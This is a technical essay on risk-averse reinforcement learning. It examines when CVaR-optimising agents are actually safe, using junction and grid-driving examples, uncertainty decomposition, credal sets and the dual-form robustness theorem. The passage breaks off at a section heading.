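# Safety claims for risk-averse agents that mistake random outcomes for model ignorance

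## Random outcomes, model ignorance and what a risk-averse agent minimises

Reinforcement learning builds decision-making software by trial and feedback. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Most agents maximise the average reward. A risk-averse agent accepts a somewhat lower average in exchange for fewer or milder bad outcomes, which is clearly what people want in some settings. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive treatment plan that works best for most patients but harms a minority. Many people would choose a gentler plan with a slightly worse average outcome. The same argument applies to self-driving cars, and it can easily lead people to call the risk-averse agent the safe one.

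Whether that step holds depends on where the danger comes from. A risk-averse agent avoids the bad outcomes that appear in its own calculations. If the calculations leave out an outcome or give it the wrong probability, the agent can fail to avoid it, however cautious it is.

### Returns, policies and tails

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return Z is the total reward that the agent collects in it, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

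Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Every transition is random, so the same policy can produce very different returns from the same state. A critic is a network that predicts the return of taking a given action in a given state. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean return, while a distributional critic predicts the whole distribution. Some agents also compute a policy's risk inside a learned or simulated model of the environment, called the nominal model.

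Take a car at a junction where a building on the corner hides the side street. The agent can drive across at normal speed, or creep forward until the street comes into view. Suppose ten crossings at normal speed give these returns:

10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, −20

The return of −20 comes from the one crossing on which another car came out from behind the building and hit the agent's car. The mean return from driving across at speed is 6. Creeping across takes longer and returns 5 every time, so an agent that maximises the mean drives across at speed.

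One way to make the agent more careful is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, E[Z] − λVar(Z), where λ sets the size of the penalty for variance. The variance of the ten returns is 76. With λ = 0.1, driving across scores 6 − 7.6 = −1.6 and creeping scores 5, so the agent creeps.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end. At level α it is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, which Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, writes as

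CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ F⁻¹(α)]

where F⁻¹(α) is the α-quantile, the return at the upper edge of that worst fraction. With α = 0.2 the two worst returns count, −20 and 7, and the CVaR is −6.5. With α = 0.1 it is −20, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary mean again. Creeping has a CVaR of 5 at every level. A policy that maximises CVaR, or a similar measure of the bad tail, is tail-averse. (Authors who work with costs instead of rewards take the high tail, and nothing else changes.)

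CVaR has largely displaced the variance penalty because, as Rigter explains, the variance penalty can lower an agent's score when its outcomes improve. Suppose one creeping crossing in ten returned 25 instead of 5, with the other nine unchanged. The mean would rise to 7, but the variance would rise to 36, so the score would fall from 5 to 3.4. The CVaR at α = 0.2 would stay at 5. CVaR also improves on the plain quantile, known in finance as value-at-risk, which doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. The 20% quantile of the ten fast crossings is 7, and it would still be 7 if the collision subtracted 2,000 points instead of 20.

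When decisions come in sequence, static CVaR applies the formula once, to the return of the whole episode, while dynamic CVaR applies it again at every step. Rigter illustrates the difference with two successive coin flips that lead to four equally likely costs, the two highest being 2 and 4. At α = 0.5, static CVaR is the average cost of the worst half of the runs, which is 3. Dynamic CVaR counts only the worse half of the transitions at each flip, which gives 4. Because it compounds bad luck across steps, dynamic CVaR can be much more conservative. Saying only that an agent "optimises CVaR" does not specify which version it uses.

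Either way, the agent minimises how bad the tail of an estimated distribution is.

### Four dangers at one junction

Suppose the agent's training data contain a hundred thousand crossings of this junction, and on one in fifty a car comes out of the side street. The agent can estimate that frequency to within a small fraction of a percentage point, but it can't tell from the data whether a car is coming this time, and another hundred thousand crossings wouldn't help. This kind of uncertainty is called outcome randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty. CVaR suits it well, because at α = 0.02 it is the average return on exactly those crossings where a car appeared.

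At a second junction, the data contain four crossings, all clear. If a car actually comes out 10% of the time, the probability of four clear crossings in a row is still about 66%. A return distribution fitted to those four crossings has no bad tail, so its CVaR looks excellent at every level. The problem here is model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. The true frequency is fixed, but the agent's estimate of it is poor and would improve with more crossings.

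Now the council closes the main road and diverts its traffic down the side street, so a car comes out at the well-recorded junction on one crossing in five. The hundred thousand records and the CVaR computed from them were accurate for last month's traffic, but they don't describe the new traffic. This difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called distribution shift.

Misspecification is harder for an agent to detect using its own model. Suppose the model treats cars as arriving independently, while a traffic light up the street releases them in groups of six. No setting of the model's parameters can represent a group, so more records only make the estimates more precise within the wrong model. The objective may also be misspecified. If the reward function deducts points for hitting vehicles but has no term for cyclists, a crossing that knocks down a cyclist counts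 as a good one, and no tail measure applied to that return will reveal the problem. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate. It observes that the standard statistical tools cannot settle this doubt because each of them operates inside a frame.

These dangers overlap in practice. For example, diverting a road causes a shift and, for a while, ignorance about the new traffic. They still need different remedies, and caution about the predicted tail is a remedy for outcome randomness.

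### The two halves of a variance

The standard way to separate randomness from ignorance is the law of total variance. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, here the frequency of cars, and let the agent hold probabilities over θ in the light of its data. Then

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z|θ)] + Var(E[Z|θ])

The term E[Var(Z|θ)] represents outcome randomness. It is the variance in returns that would remain if θ were known, averaged over the candidate values of θ. The term Var(E[Z|θ]) represents model ignorance and measures how much the mean return varies across those values. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applied this split to neural networks.

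Suppose a clear crossing returns 10 and a collision returns −20, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the side street is empty or that it is busy, with a car coming out one time in five. If the street is empty, the mean return is 10 and the variance is 0. If it is busy, the mean is 4 and the variance is 144. The randomness term is the average of the two variances, which is 72. The ignorance term is the variance of the two means, which is 9. The total variance is 81.

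On another street, the agent has excellent data and the frequency is exactly one in ten. The variance of a single crossing is also 81, all of it from randomness. The whole predicted distribution is the same, a 10% chance of −20 and a 90% chance of 10, so CVaR is the same at every level. Someone who sees only the blended distribution cannot tell whether the agent understands the street well or is guessing.

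The example also shows that the terms of the split may not measure what their labels suggest. The randomness term is 72, but the street's true randomness is either 0 or 144. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes this objection to the version of the split that uses entropy, a different measure of spread. It argues that, with limited data, the "aleatoric" term only estimates the uncertainty that will remain after unlimited data, and that the estimate can be very inaccurate. Learning more can also increase the total variance, which rises from 81 to 144 if the street turns out to be the busy one.

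A single distributional critic is trained to estimate randomness only. Its target is Var(Z|θ) at the true θ, the spread of returns in the environment that produced the data, which the first term averages. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin that has come up heads n times and tails n times. As n grows, a belief about the coin's bias narrows around one half, while a distributional estimate fitted to the same flips concentrates at 0 and 1 and does not narrow. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) states that uncertainty about the mean return falls, on average, as data accumulate, while the spread of returns does not depend on the amount of data.

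The reason lies in the training target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equation behind distributional critics as

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(S′, A′)

where the two sides have equal distributions, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. In training, the algorithm takes a recorded step, adds the reward to the discounted distribution that the critic itself predicts for the next state, and nudges the critic's prediction towards the sum. The ingredients are a reward, a discount factor and a prediction. None of them is a count of how often the data visited the state, and none is a penalty for having visited it seldom. Four clear crossings and four million clear crossings produce the same target, and the prediction that fits it best is the same narrow distribution. A state missing from the data contributes no target at all, so the critic's output there is whatever the network happens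 to extrapolate, wide or narrow.

Estimating the ignorance term requires an extra component, commonly an ensemble of several networks with different random starting points and often different subsets of the data. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) use an ensemble of distributional critics, each of which predicts a list of quantiles. They estimate randomness by averaging the members' lists and taking the variance of the resulting distribution. They estimate ignorance by measuring the members' disagreement about each quantile and averaging it over the quantiles. They also state that distributional reinforcement learning does not by itself separate randomness from ignorance.

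Even the randomness estimate needs checking. Prasad audited critics of three standard designs in 33 training runs on small versions of Atari games. The audit restarted the game from saved states and played each of the two best actions 2,000 times. It concentrated on states where the critic predicted a risk trade-off, with neither action better in every respect. Depending on the game and the design, the replays refuted 40–95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs. For one of the designs, Prasad also shuffled the predictions at random among the audited states, and the refutation rate was nearly the same (81%, against 79% without shuffling). In some Breakout positions, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 replays gave the same return, yet the critic predicted wide distributions that differed between the actions.

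The critics can learn risk where it is large and plainly visible. In a test corridor that Prasad built with real gambles of known size, the same audit confirmed 97% of the states. But training the critic to maximise CVaR did not fix the problem on the games, where 88–98% of the strongest predictions still failed. Acting on the predicted CVaR helped in Breakout, where it picked the truly safer action 81% of the time, against 44% for ignoring risk. In Seaquest it did worse than ignoring risk, picking the safer action 34% of the time against 63%. Prasad found no signal that a user could check beforehand to predict whether it would help or harm.

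### Random to whom?

So far we have treated the car behind the building as random, which it is to the driver. But a camera across the road has a clear view of it. If the camera sends its footage to the agent, most of the randomness at that junction disappears, even though the traffic hasn't changed.

Structural reliability engineers faced this problem well before machine learning researchers did. In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The same uncertainty can therefore change category when the sensors or the model change. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce the supposedly irreducible part.

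This complicates safety claims, because uncertainty is "irreducible" only relative to what the agent observes, and its designers chose what it observes. A tail-averse policy that creeps across the junction may be compensating for the lack of a forty-dollar camera. It may also be treating as random something that another road user knows and is acting on.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, also challenges the distinction. Researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data, and usually measure it by mutual information, roughly how much knowing θ would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure. The proof uses a small example that can be adapted to the junction. If every record dates from daytime, the agent may not know whether the side street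 is busy at night, which depends on whether a factory runs a night shift. Daytime traffic provides no evidence about the shift. The uncertainty is not randomness, since anyone who knows about the shift can predict the night traffic. It also doesn't vanish with more training data, because a million more daytime crossings would leave it unchanged, although observing the junction for one night would remove it.

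Young therefore divides the epistemic part into what more data of the same kind can reduce and what only data from elsewhere can reduce. The example is extreme because the daytime records are useless, but Young also bounds the milder case. If one record in ten thousand comes from the night, the agent needs on the order of ten thousand records to learn much. This is distribution shift seen from the training side, and it explains why a large dataset is weak reassurance unless its source is stated.

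In the same paper, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a slightly noisy version of the problem, where the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats (a unit of information) however long training lasts. Disagreement among the networks still fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight had converged on the same hedged answer of fifty-fifty. Ensemble disagreement may still be useful, but low disagreement is not proof that epistemic uncertainty is low.

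*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) cites a defence of the distinction between random outcomes and model ignorance by Sale and colleagues (2026), who regard its alleged failures as "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Bickford Smith and colleagues would rather replace the distinction, because researchers have used two words for too many different quantities. The outcome of this debate matters less for judging a risk-averse agent than it might seem. Young's counterexample, the roadside camera and the four clear crossings all raise the same practical question, which cannot be answered from the predicted tail alone: what other data or sensors would change that tail, and by how much?

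### The disputed claim

The claim is that the policy is safe because it is tail-averse. A tail-averse policy keeps the worst fraction of returns as high as possible under the nominal model or the critic's prediction. This implies safety on the road only if the predicted distribution of returns is accurate in its bad tail under the conditions of use, and everything that counts as harm produces a low return.

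Rigter makes the first part explicit, writing in the thesis that ordinary risk-sensitive methods address scenarios in which the decision process is known or the agent can gather unlimited experience in the true one. Under those conditions only outcome randomness is left, and it is sensible to maximise CVaR. CVaR can also be expressed mathematically as a worst case over altered models, which covers some errors in the nominal model but not others. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the general point that the optimality of a decision under a set of beliefs implies nothing about how well those beliefs match reality. The short form of the claim leaves out the premise, so it no longer calls for evidence that the premise is true.

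## A driving agent that has not yet seen a crash

The bad tail of a predicted distribution is most obviously wrong when the data don't yet contain the accident. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, built a small driving task around this case. A car has to reach a target on a grid with 64 free cells. Each step deducts 1 point, and reaching the target earns 40. Six hazard cells, in two lanes of three, lie across the direct road, and entering any of them causes a crash with probability 0.1. A crash ends the drive and deducts 8 points instead of 1.

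The direct road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, so about 27% of drives end in a crash (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). A drive without a crash returns 40 − 8 = 32. The direct road's mean return is 20.4, which is consistent with crashes at the third, fourth or fifth step, with returns of −10, −11 or −12. A detour of 26 steps avoids the hazard and always returns 14.

The direct road has a higher mean than the detour, 20.4 against 14. But its CVaR at α = 0.1 is much lower, because the worst tenth of its drives are all crashes and average −11.8, while the detour scores 14. An agent that knew the crash probability and maximised this CVaR would take the detour.

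The agent has to estimate that probability from a fixed dataset, without any trial drives. The dataset holds 1,000 crash-free visits to every ordinary cell but only k visits to each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three ways of planning from it:

- The mean-maximiser estimates each cell's crash probability as crashes divided by visits, and picks the route with the highest mean return.
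- The point-estimate CVaR agent uses the same estimates but picks the route with the highest CVaR at α = 0.1.
- The credal agent also maximises CVaR at α = 0.1, but guards against every crash probability that the data leave plausible for each cell.

The point-estimate CVaR agent stands in for much of the risk-averse literature. It computes exactly the optimum that methods such as CeSoR (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022, *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*) approach by sampling. Greenberg and colleagues tested CeSoR on a similar maze, where a guard appears on the short path in 20% of episodes and demands a payment. They call such varying conditions "epistemic uncertainty", but the guard appears at random, so this is outcome randomness in the sense used here. Unlike the offline driver, CeSoR also assumes some control over training conditions, which it uses to sample more episodes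 with a guard.

### Five visits without a crash

A hazard cell shows no crash in k visits with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 59% for five visits. If every cell has been visited five times, there is a 0.9¹⁵ chance, about 21%, that none of the three cells in a given lane has a recorded crash, and a 37% chance that this is true of at least one of the two lanes. The planner can choose its lane, so it tends to end up in the one that by chance has fewer recorded crashes.

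When the data for a lane contain no crashes, every estimated crash probability is 0/5 = 0, so the predicted returns have no bad tail, as with the four clear crossings at the junction. The direct road's CVaR is 32 at every level, and the agent drives into the hazard. Lowering α, the usual way to make a CVaR agent more careful, changes nothing here. The worst-case form of CVaR doesn't help either, because it only reweights outcomes with a nonzero estimated probability.

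Even one recorded crash may not be enough. If the estimated crash probability of the whole route is some q below 0.1, and a crash returns about −11, the CVaR is

(−11q + 32(0.1 − q)) / 0.1 = 32 − 430q

which falls below the detour's 14 once q exceeds about 4.2%. One crash in 20 visits to one cell gives an estimate of 5% and sends the agent round the detour. One crash in 30 visits gives 3.3%, and if the rest of the lane is clean the agent still drives through.

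### Every crash probability the records leave plausible

The credal agent replaces the single estimate with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. The article motivates credal sets with an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on red has a known chance of one third, while a bet on blue has a chance anywhere between zero and two thirds. Many people prefer the bet on red. Aversion to unknown probabilities explains this preference, but aversion to a bad tail does not, since both bets pay the same prizes.

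To decide which crash probabilities are plausible, Löhr and colleagues use relative likelihood. Take a cell with k visits and no crash. If its true crash probability is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ᵏ. The best-fitting value is p = 0, which gives the record a chance of 1. The relative likelihood of p is the ratio of the two, simply (1 − p)ᵏ, and p stays in the set as long as this ratio is at least some cut c:

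(1 − p)ᵏ ≥ c, so p ≤ 1 − c^(1/k)

With c = 0.05, the upper limit after five clean visits is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.451. After thirty it is 0.095. The paper's own setting is c = 0.15, which gives somewhat lower limits. (It writes α for the cut and τ for the tail level.)

| Crash-free visits k | Chance of such a record at a hazard cell | Upper limit, c = 0.05 | Upper limit, c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
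| 1 | 90% | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.451 | 0.316 |
| 8 | 43% | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.139 | 0.090 |
| 30 | 4% | 0.095 | 0.061 |

The estimate is zero in every row, so only the upper limit distinguishes one visit from thirty.

The limit can also be too low. The true probability is 0.1, and with a cut of c = 0.15 the set excludes it after 20 clean visits. This will happen to some cells by luck, and a higher cut makes it more common. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten flips of a fair coin, where the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6 and a cut of 0.9 leaves the true 0.5 outside the set. In the driving task the error does little harm, because three cells at 0.09 still give a 25% chance of a crash, far above the few per cent that would make a CVaR agent avoid them.

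The set alone doesn't determine a decision. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for making decisions with such a set, including Γ-maximax, which judges each option by its most favourable distribution. Under that rule, a cell with a clean record would look perfectly safe again. Löhr and colleagues use the opposite rule, Γ-maximin, and combine it with CVaR. For each route, the planner finds the crash probabilities within the cells' intervals that give the worst CVaR, then picks the route whose worst CVaR is best. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which an adversary chooses the worst estimates of the actions' values from a set learned from fixed data.

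### Routes and crash rates

For each k, Löhr and colleagues drew 150 datasets, let every agent plan a route from each, and drove each route 1,000 times under the true probabilities. The mean-maximiser crashed in 27% of drives, averaged over k. Its mean return was 19.1, a little below the direct road's 20.4, because with few records it sometimes avoided a cell with a recorded crash by driving through a fourth hazard cell. More data can't prevent its crashes, since the direct road has the higher mean return.

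The point-estimate CVaR agent also drove into the hazard while the cells had few visits, and switched to the detour as crashes accumulated in the records. The credal agent took the detour at every k, with a crash rate of 0%. The two CVaR agents had the same objective and data, so the difference between them comes from the credal set.

The appendix repeats the test on a grid of 100 by 120 cells. A belt of 329 hazard cells, twelve rows deep, blocks the direct route, and each cell has a crash probability of 0.012. Crossing twelve of them gives 1 − 0.988¹² = 0.135. The direct route returns 169.4 on average and the detour 164, so the mean favours the hazard only slightly. Over 30 datasets for each k, the results were:

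| Agent | Few visits per hazard cell | More visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-maximiser | Direct route, about 13% crashes | The same at every k, up to 400 |
| Point-estimate CVaR | Direct route up to k = 67, about 13% crashes | Still crossed the hazard in 73% of datasets at k = 90; safe from k = 167 |
| Credal | Detour from k = 1, no crashes | Detour, no crashes |

The middle row is worse for the point-estimate agent than it first looks. At k = 67, the belt has received 329 × 67 = 22,043 visits, which at a crash probability of 0.012 per visit means about 265 recorded crashes. The agent therefore has plenty of evidence that the belt is dangerous. But it estimates every cell separately, and about 45% of the cells still have no recorded crash. The car can move diagonally, so the planner can steer it along those cells. Searching for the best route makes the estimation error worse, because the search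 favours cells whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

This also shows that the baseline was easy to beat. An estimate that pooled the whole belt would have put the crash probability near 0.012 and exposed the tail long before k = 67. On the small map, adding one imaginary crash and one imaginary safe visit to each cell's record, an old statistical correction, would turn 0/30 into 1/32. Three such cells make a 9% crash risk, enough to make a CVaR agent take the detour. Löhr and colleagues tested neither alternative. Their result shows that CVaR doesn't protect an agent from a zero estimate, but not that credal sets are the only remedy or the best one.

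They do have a good argument for keeping CVaR alongside the set. An agent could instead maximise the worst plausible mean, like the agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which were built with AI safety in mind. On the driving grid, such an agent would avoid the hazard while it had few records. With enough data, its set would shrink towards the true 0.1, and it would go back to the direct road for the 20.4.

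### Corrupted images and missing patients

An agent can count its visits to a grid cell, but no two photographs are quite the same, so for images Löhr and colleagues replace k with a weighted count of similar training examples. They measure similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained network uses to represent its inputs. An image with few close neighbours gets a low count and a wide set of plausible class probabilities.

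A network trained on microscope images of blood cells became less accurate as the test images were corrupted more severely, across five levels. The sets from earlier credal methods widened only slightly, while the new ones widened substantially. On tissue images, the full method matched or beat the risk-averse baselines on the CVaR of the log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Its average loss was slightly higher on clean images and lower under heavy corruption. CVaR alone is a weak test here because, as the cut approaches zero, the predictions become uniform across classes, which scores well on CVaR but is useless as a diagnosis.

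A simulated hospital triage task is closer to the driving task. Sending a patient with sepsis home has a cost of 20, far more than any precaution, and one subgroup of septic patients has unusual features that appear almost only in healthy people in the training data. SQwash, which trains a network to minimise CVaR, avoided the catastrophic decisions when the training data contained any septic patients from this subgroup, but failed in the same way as an ordinary network when there were none. The credal method's CVaR stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 across all the numbers of such patients tested. In the main test, with about six of them in the training data, its CVaR was 6.7, compared with 10.2 for the ordinary network, but its mean cost was higher, at 1.97 compared with 1.63.

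The method depends on the embeddings. If the network represents an unfamiliar image much like a familiar one, the count is high and the set is narrow, so the method is confident without good reason. Löhr and colleagues say this sensitivity needs closer study and leave open whether their sets can come with formal guarantees.

### When the unknown road is harmless

In the driving task, the designers knew which cells were hazardous and gave only those cells few records, so an agent that avoids poorly recorded cells also avoids the danger. In real data, the dangerous road may be a busy one with many records. After a shift like the diverted traffic at the junction, those old records would still give a narrow interval around the old crash rate. The task also includes crashes as a possible outcome in every cell and sets the penalty for them, but no interval would help with a harm missing from the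 reward, like the cyclist at the junction.

The agent also needs enough data on the detour. After 1,000 clean visits to each ordinary cell, the upper limit on that cell's crash probability is 0.0019, which gives a worst-case crash probability of 4.6% over the detour's 25 intermediate cells. With only 100 visits per cell, the limit would be 0.019. The last ten cells alone could then cause a crash in 17% of drives, each with a return of −23 or lower because the negative rewards for most of the trip would already have accumulated. No crash on the direct road has a return below −14. The credal agent would therefore choose the direct road, even if it knew the hazard's true probability exactly.

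On the map as tested, the detour returns an average of 14 points per drive, 6.4 fewer than the direct road's 20.4, but the agent avoids a crash in more than a quarter of drives. If the suspected cells were harmless, the direct road would return 32 points every time and the detour would lose 18 points per drive. With the paper's settings, the credal agent would need close to 80 crash-free visits to each of the three cells before it switched to the direct road. It won't make those visits while it takes the detour, so the loss continues until someone else drives the direct road or arranges a test.

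## The theorem that links tail-aversion to robustness against model error

The credal planner on the driving grid coped with wrong crash estimates because its designers gave it a set of alternatives to plan against. There is a good argument that an ordinary CVaR agent already has such a set. For a fixed policy, CVaR equals the lowest mean return over a family of altered models, so the policy's mean return in each of those models is at least its CVaR. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) state on this basis, in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, that "optimizing a CVaR objective introduces robustness to model misspecification".

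The equality is a theorem, and the family of models has an exact definition, so we can calculate which errors it includes.

### The worst reweighting of the episodes

Fix a policy, and let P be the nominal model's probability distribution over trajectories, the complete sequences of states and actions in an episode. Imagine an adversary who wants the mean return to be as low as possible. The adversary may replace P with another distribution Q, but may not multiply the probability of any trajectory by more than 1/α. The lowest mean return the adversary can reach is the CVaR:

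CVaR_α(Z) = min { E_Q[Z] : Q(τ) ≤ P(τ)/α for every trajectory τ }

This is the dual form of CVaR. Each of the ten fast crossings at the junction had probability 0.1. At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise any of these probabilities to 0.5. It lowers the mean most by putting half the probability on the collision (−20) and half on the next-worst crossing (7). The mean is then −6.5, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier.

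The proof is short. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any number q, the return Z is at least q − (q − Z)₊, so every permitted Q satisfies

E_Q[Z] ≥ q − E_Q[(q − Z)₊] ≥ q − (1/α) E_P[(q − Z)₊]

The second step holds because (q − Z)₊ is never negative and Q is at most P/α. If q is the α-quantile, the right-hand side equals the CVaR, so no permitted Q gives a mean below it. For the crossings, q is 7 and the right-hand side is 7 − 5 × 2.7 = −6.5. The adversary reaches this bound by multiplying the probabilities of the worst fraction α of episodes by 1/α and setting the rest to zero.

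The safety argument is that if the true world, under the same policy, produces one of the permitted distributions, its mean return is at least the nominal CVaR. Suppose collisions happen on three crossings in ten instead of one. That triples a probability the adversary could have multiplied by five, so the guarantee applies, and the true mean of 0.2 is above −6.5. An advantage of this approach is that nobody had to predict this particular error in advance.

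### One budget for the whole episode

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, expressed the result in terms of the transitions of a Markov decision process. Their adversary multiplies each transition probability at step t by a factor δ_t, keeping the total probability out of every state at 1. Along any trajectory, the product of the factors must stay within a budget η:

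δ₁(x₁|x₀) · δ₂(x₂|x₁) · … · δ_T(x_T|x_{T−1}) ≤ η

Their Proposition 1 states that the worst mean within this budget equals the CVaR at level 1/η. A large change early in the episode leaves less budget for later changes, so, in their words, "the worst cannot happen at each time". They conclude that CVaR offers a single framework for both random outcomes and modelling errors.

Strictly, the equality needs a more flexible adversary than the proposition describes. Suppose an agent flips two fair coins and loses a point for each tails, and let α = 0.75. The CVaR is the mean of the worst three of the four equally likely trajectories, −4/3. To reach it, the adversary must make the second coin always land tails after heads but leave it fair after tails. If the state doesn't record the first flip, an adversary that can only change transition probabilities can't do this, and the lowest mean it can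 reach is −7/6. The proof in the appendix avoids the problem by reweighting whole trajectories. The safety guarantee still holds, because the less flexible adversary can't do more damage.

Dynamic CVaR gives the adversary a new budget at every step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) writes it as a worst case over a separate set of next-state probabilities at each step. At α = 0.1, the factors over 100 steps can multiply to 10¹⁰⁰ instead of 10. Dynamic CVaR therefore tolerates much larger errors, but this also makes it very conservative.

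### What a budget of ten covers

At α = 0.1, the guarantee applies only if no trajectory is more than ten times as probable as the model predicts. An event with a predicted probability of 0.001 can therefore have a true probability of up to 0.01. If it happens in 5% of episodes, the ratio is 50 and the guarantee does not apply.

The allowed error is much smaller when it recurs at every step. If every transition along a 100-step trajectory is more probable than the model predicts by the same factor, that factor can be at most 10^(1/100), or about 1.023, which is an error of about 2.3% per step.

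This condition is stricter than necessary, since the mean can stay above the CVaR even when a few trajectories exceed the limit. Suppose the model predicts a 1% chance of a slip at each step, each slip loses one point and nothing else affects the return. The table shows, by direct calculation, how high the true chance of a slip can be before the true mean falls below the nominal CVaR at α = 0.1.

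| Steps in the episode | Predicted mean number of slips | Mean in the worst tenth of predicted episodes | Highest true chance of a slip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 16 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 118 | 1.2% |

Over a long episode, random slips partly average out, so the predicted tail lies closer to the mean in relative terms, but a modelling error persists because the agent meets the same wrong probability at every step. CVaR therefore gives the least protection in long tasks with small, persistent errors, which simulators often have.

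No value of α covers an event with a nominal probability of zero, like a crash for the driver with a clean record. Godbout and Durand (2025) mention this property of the dual form in passing in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. Löhr and colleagues note more generally that when the estimate is wrong, the true distribution may lie outside the set, and the worst case within the set then "offers no protection".

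The guarantee can still hold when the model omits some kinds of accident, because it depends only on returns. It is enough that, for every z, the true probability of a return of z or lower is at most 1/α times the predicted one. An unforeseen kind of collision may meet this condition if the model already predicts enough other accidents with equally low returns, but not if the collision is worse than anything in the model.

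### Moved obstacles and changed physics

The experiments support the claim more strongly than the theorem alone would suggest. Chow and colleagues planned routes on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction, each step cost 1, and hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the run. After planning, they shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability one half and ran each policy 400 times on the altered maps. The policy with the lowest mean cost failed more than 120 times. The CVaR policy, with α = 0.11, failed 5 times, and its successful runs cost only 4% more.

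But a crash in a cell that was free on the original map has a nominal probability of zero, so the reweighting of trajectories doesn't cover it. More likely, the CVaR policy had already learned from the random moves to keep its distance from obstacles. A margin that protects against one stray step also protects against an obstacle that has moved by one cell, but not against a new obstacle in the middle of the chosen route.

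Foffano and colleagues generated whole trajectories with a diffusion model, which turns noise into data. They steered it towards low returns while keeping the reweighting within 1/α, and trained a policy on the results. They then tested the policy on simulated robots with altered masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. It usually matched or beat the alternatives, including a method that trains on randomly varied physics, but on some tasks its returns still fell under extreme changes. The researchers suspect that the generator, which produces trajectories plausible under the original physics, rarely produced ones relevant to those changes. One would expect this limitation from a method that multiplies nominal probabilities.

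Designers who set α = 0.1 usually mean that they care about the worst tenth of episodes, but to use the theorem they must also believe that the model is wrong by no more than a factor of ten. That belief is a factual claim about the model, and a preference for caution does not make it true.

### The true mean and the true tail

Even inside the permitted set, the guarantee covers only the mean return in the true world, which is not enough for someone who chose CVaR out of concern about bad episodes. Suppose that four in ten of the fast crossings actually end in a collision. This is within the budget at α = 0.2, and the true mean of −2.7 is above the nominal CVaR of −6.5, as guaranteed. But the worst fifth of real crossings are all collisions, so the true CVaR is −20.

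To bound the true CVaR at some level β, apply the dual form twice. The true distribution Q is at most P/α. The true CVaR at β is the lowest mean over distributions that are at most Q/β, and all of these are at most P/(αβ). Therefore

true CVaR at level β ≥ nominal CVaR at level αβ

With α and β both at 0.2, the relevant nominal level is 0.04, where the CVaR is −20. To protect the worst 5% of real episodes against tenfold errors, a designer has to look at the worst 0.5% of predicted episodes, or five in every thousand simulated. The model's predictions of these episodes are usually based on the least data.

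*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) gives a version of this rule in which model errors of up to a factor K turn level α into α/K. But it limits the factor separately at each transition, which makes the rule too optimistic over several steps. With the two fair coins and K = 2, the coins could both land tails every time, for a mean of −2. For the mean (α = 1), the rule gives the nominal CVaR at level 1/2, which is only −1.5. The rule holds only if K limits the ratio over the whole episode.

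### Choosing the errors to guard against

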